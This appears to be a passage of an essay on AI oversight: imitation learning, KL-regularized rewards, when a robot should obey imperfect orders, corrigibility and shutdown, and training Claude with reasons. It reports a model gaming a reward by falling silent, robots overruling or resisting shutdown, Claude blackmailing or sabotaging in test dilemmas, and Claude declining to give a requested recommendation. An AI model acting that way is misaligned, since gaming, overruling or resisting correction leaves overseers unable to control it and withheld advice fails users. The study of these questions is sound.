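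*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, uses a video game as an example. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't do, and Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human. An AI player that tries to collect stars to look human may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Under Christiano's procedure, the human stops collecting stars and scores points in ways that the AI player can learn.

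This approach is attractive because only Hugh aims at a result in the world, while Arthur just tries to look like Hugh. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will conclude that the action wasn't Hugh's, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions.

The procedure can teach only what Hugh and Arthur can both do in a way that looks the same. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, which may be hard if Eva is a large neural network. And Eva has to distinguish success from failure. In the vault example, an Eva that saw only the camera picture would accept a faked diamond as a success.

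Christiano disputes the common assumption that copying would limit a system to human ability. He argues that the person giving the demonstration can use other AI systems, so the model learns to imitate the person and those systems working together. He calls it an open question whether this could make full use of what AI can do.

### Rewards on top of imitation

When developers train a language model further with rewards, they may penalize its KL divergence from the original model, which imitates text, to keep it from becoming too strange. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this can fail even if the people who produced the data were entirely trustworthy.

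A careful imitator assigns some probability to things a person would never do, especially simple ones, because the person's behavior in a new situation is uncertain. Suppose it assigns one such behavior a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a new model is penalized for departing from the imitator, switching to this behavior adds a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. After the switch, the imitator assigns a high probability to the behavior continuing, so carrying on adds almost no further penalty. The new model is then close to the imitator but infinitely far from the person, who had zero probability of behaving this way.

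They tested this by training Mixtral, a language model, as a schoolteacher in a chat with a pupil played by the original Mixtral. The reward was higher when the pupil's replies sounded more positive. The whole conversation had a KL budget of 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, the trained schoolteacher used much of it early on and then said nothing. The pupil also fell silent, and each silent reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the original model's conversations over these 88.7% of the time.

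With a budget of 10, the schoolteacher was silent less consistently, and the judge still preferred the original in 84.7% of comparisons. That budget allows behavior that the imitator would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a schoolteacher repeatedly saying nothing to a pupil who is trying to talk.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help. It keeps every plausible explanation of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of them. If one explanation puts two actions at 70% and 30% and another puts them at 50% each, the imitator uses 50% and 30%, and asks a person the remaining 20% of the time. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and a KL limit on how far the trained model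 can diverge from the imitator then prevents the model from taking it. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that staying so close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to keep the caution without the ceiling. Their agent pursues rewards, which in reality lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a very bad reward, −L, is also possible. Say that L is 99 and the agent now earns 0.9. A new plan that would pay 1, but has a chance p of leading to −99 for good, is worth

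1 − 100p

The plan beats 0.9 only if p is below 0.1%, and the agent can rarely be that sure about something new. If even its best option is worth −1 or less (here, if p is at least 2%), the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. It also lets a mentor take over at random so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The probability of a random takeover falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

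Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent's own choices never cause a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has already caused one. These guarantees hold for an ideal agent that no computer could run, and they protect people only if the mentors are safe.

### Orders from an imperfect person

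The cost of pure obedience is easier to calculate in a simpler model. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot, meaning any autonomous system. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot doesn't know what they want and can learn it only from the orders. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and comfort, and the weights are the person's preferences. The chance of each order is proportional to

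exp(value of the action/β)

where a larger β means more mistakes. A robot that simply obeys gets the value of whatever the person orders. The other kind of robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the preferences, and then does what seems best. Milli and colleagues prove that if its model of the person is right, the best robot of this kind does at least as well as the obedient one in every round. It can do strictly better only by sometimes disobeying. If the person never makes mistakes, the two robots behave identically.

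For example, suppose a car can take a fast route or a quiet one. The passenger always prefers the same route, which is worth 1 more than the other, and the car initially assigns equal probability to each being the preferred one. With β = 0.72, the passenger orders the preferred route on 80% of days, so an obedient car takes it on 80% of days. A car that follows the majority of the first five daily orders has a 94.2% chance of taking the preferred route on the fifth day. If the first four orders were for the quiet route and the fifth is for the fast one, the odds are 64 to 1 that the fifth was a mistake (a probability of 98.5%), so the car disobeys. The same kind of averaging let a chess model outplay the people it learned from, but here it is applied to one person's repeated orders.

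If the passenger were right only 60% of the time, the car would be right 68.3% of the time on the fifth day, a gain of 8 points rather than 14. But it could eventually gain up to 40 points instead of 20. In simulations, Milli and colleagues also found that a robot gains more in the long run from overruling a less reliable person, but takes longer to learn when to do so.

### When the robot is wrong about the person

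All of this depends on the robot considering everything the person cares about. Now suppose the passenger prefers the fast route on dry days and the quiet one on icy days, because the fast route is dangerous when icy, and that the car has no feature for ice. After enough orders, most of them for the fast route, the car concludes that the passenger wants the fast route and always takes it. Over 100 days, 10 of them icy, the expected mistakes are:

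| | Mistakes on dry days | Mistakes on icy days | Total | Total cost if an icy mistake counts 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient car | 18 | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| Car that infers preferences | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The second car makes half as many mistakes but does far more harm. On icy days it overrules the passenger 8 times out of 10, wrongly each time, and with as much confidence as when it corrects a real mistake.

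In their simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than an obedient one. Extra, irrelevant features made a robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. The researchers therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest that robots begin with a period of complete obedience. During this period, the robot considers each order separately and finds the preferences that would make that order most likely. If even those preferences would lead the robot to choose a different action, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

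The test would not help the car, though. With two routes, any single order fits some fixed preference, so the car would pass the test and then start ignoring the passenger on icy days. A trial period in summer wouldn't include any icy days.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects more generally that a robot able to detect only some errors in its model will still ignore people when the model has other errors. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. When θ is 1, the faulty robot calculates a gain of 54 from an action that loses 50, and no order will stop it. This happens 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value of using the robot by 2.5. The action can gain at most 2, so using the robot loses value on average whatever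 the person orders.

Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to follow it. If the programmers instead make the robot always shut down when ordered, the person can earn 0.9 on average by ordering a safer action worth 1 and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations in which shutdown is possible. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified part of the program than on the whole model of human preferences being right.

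*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot that infers preferences will accept shutdown. One condition is that the robot knows everything the person has observed. This may not hold in the car, because the passenger may have seen ice that the sensors missed.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

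### Facts and permissions

In their model, an order is only evidence that helps the robot guess preferences the person already has. Labels about facts are also only evidence. If a doctor labels a healthy eye diseased, the eye is still healthy, and specialists can show that the doctor was wrong. A student model meant to be accurate should sometimes depart from such labels.

Permission is different, because the overseer's decision can be what makes an answer right. If the owner of a computer refuses to let a model delete a folder, deleting it is unauthorized, even if the folder contains only junk and the owner would have agreed on any other day. Even if the model is right to be 98.5% sure that the owner would normally say yes, it doesn't have permission.

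One could add this to the robot's calculation as a penalty, c, for overruling an order. When the car is 98.5% sure that an order was a slip, overruling it gains 1 if the car is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.985 − 0.015 = 0.97. The car should overrule the order if c is zero, as in the model of Milli and colleagues, but obey if c is above 0.97, even though the order was almost certainly a slip. The car can't learn c from past orders, because they show which route the passenger likes but not how much it matters that the passenger gets to choose. In practice the car could ask the passenger, which the model doesn't allow.

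When the question is whether something is permitted, the trusted answer is whatever the person with the authority decided. A student can correct an overseer only by showing that the overseer misspoke, had no authority to decide, or relied on false information. There can be several levels of authority. Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, notes that the company's rules for its models let an operator's instructions override some rules but not others.

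A person who approves a plan after seeing a faked camera picture hasn't agreed to what is really happening. So a model that obeys its overseer about permissions also has to be honest with them about facts, including facts they don't expect. Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) describes AI systems that follow the words and intent of instructions and report faithfully on what they do and observe. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) calls the aim "robust reasonable compliance" rather than a love of humanity.

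Values fall somewhere between facts and permissions. Some preferences rest on a factual mistake, as when a rater prefers a flattering answer until they learn that it was false. Others, such as a liking for short answers, involve no mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether a purely moral judgment can be mistaken in the way a diagnosis can, but few people think an overseer's approval makes cruelty right in the way an owner's approval authorizes a deletion.

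A single label often combines a factual judgment with a person's decision. For example, whether a patient should have an operation depends on both the scan and the patient's consent. If a patient with a dangerous tumor refuses surgery, the label is "no", and a model that sees only the scan and the label may learn that such tumors are harmless. Separate labels for the diagnosis and the patient's decision would let the model learn to read scans better than the doctor without learning to overrule patients.

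### Training with reasons

Labels also leave out the overseer's reasons for choosing them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether including those reasons helps. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the right course of action, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it explained its values more often. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

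The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test, with a user facing the dilemma and the assistant giving advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a last step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave), the rate was 19%.

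This is good evidence that copying correct actions can teach less than copying the reasoning behind them. But the model was still copying, since it learned to reproduce text that another instance of Claude had written. The rewriting may also have improved more than the reasons in the responses. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

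Their explanation for the original misbehavior also matters for the case for imitation. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Cohen and Hutter answered the objection about stories by saying that human authors can't write a plan that would really take over the world. Any competent author can write a blackmail email that would work, though, so their answer applies to extinction but not to lesser harms.

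### Stating an objection and complying

In the experiments with dilemmas, the most effective instruction was to argue loudly against rules the model found unjust but let humans make the final decision. The instruction also included openness and respect for established rules, so deference alone may not explain why it worked best. Still, it is a compromise between copying and judging, because the model says what it thinks is right and then does what the overseer decides.

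The benefit depends on what the overseer does with the objections. In the clinic example, the student was right and the doctor wrong on 9% of images, and the reverse was true on 3.75%. Suppose the student reports every disagreement and the doctor makes the final decision:

| What happens when they disagree | Change from the doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The doctor ignores every objection | 0 |
| The doctor accepts half the objections, regardless of merit | +2.6 points |
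| The student's grade always stands | +5.25 points |
| The doctor accepts 70% of the right objections and 20% of the wrong ones | +5.55 points |

If the doctor can tell good objections from bad ones, the doctor and student together do better than either alone. If not, a student who complies gives up at least half of what they could have added. Overseers of very capable systems may often be unable to judge objections. In the vault example, they couldn't confirm an objection that the camera picture is fake.

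Reading 15,000 objections also takes a lot of time. If the overseer rewards the student for objections that turn out to be persuasive, the student may learn to persuade. If the overseer penalizes objections that seem wrong, the student may learn to object only when the overseer would agree, which is how a human simulator behaves. The rule also needs exceptions, because some orders are bad enough that a model should refuse them. Refusing to take part is a much smaller exception than secretly working against the order. Secret resistance would leave the overseer unable to correct a model with faulty values, like Carey's robot.

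A model can also defer too much. In one of the advice examples that Kutasov and colleagues published, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. They can currently affect up to 10% of the network, and the architect suggests 20% or 25%. In the invented scenario, attackers took over three control nodes while staff waited for approval, but the approval rule existed because an automated defense had once cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude offers several useful considerations but declines to recommend a number, because it thinks the grid's operators and leaders should decide. It could have given its best estimate and still left the decision to them.
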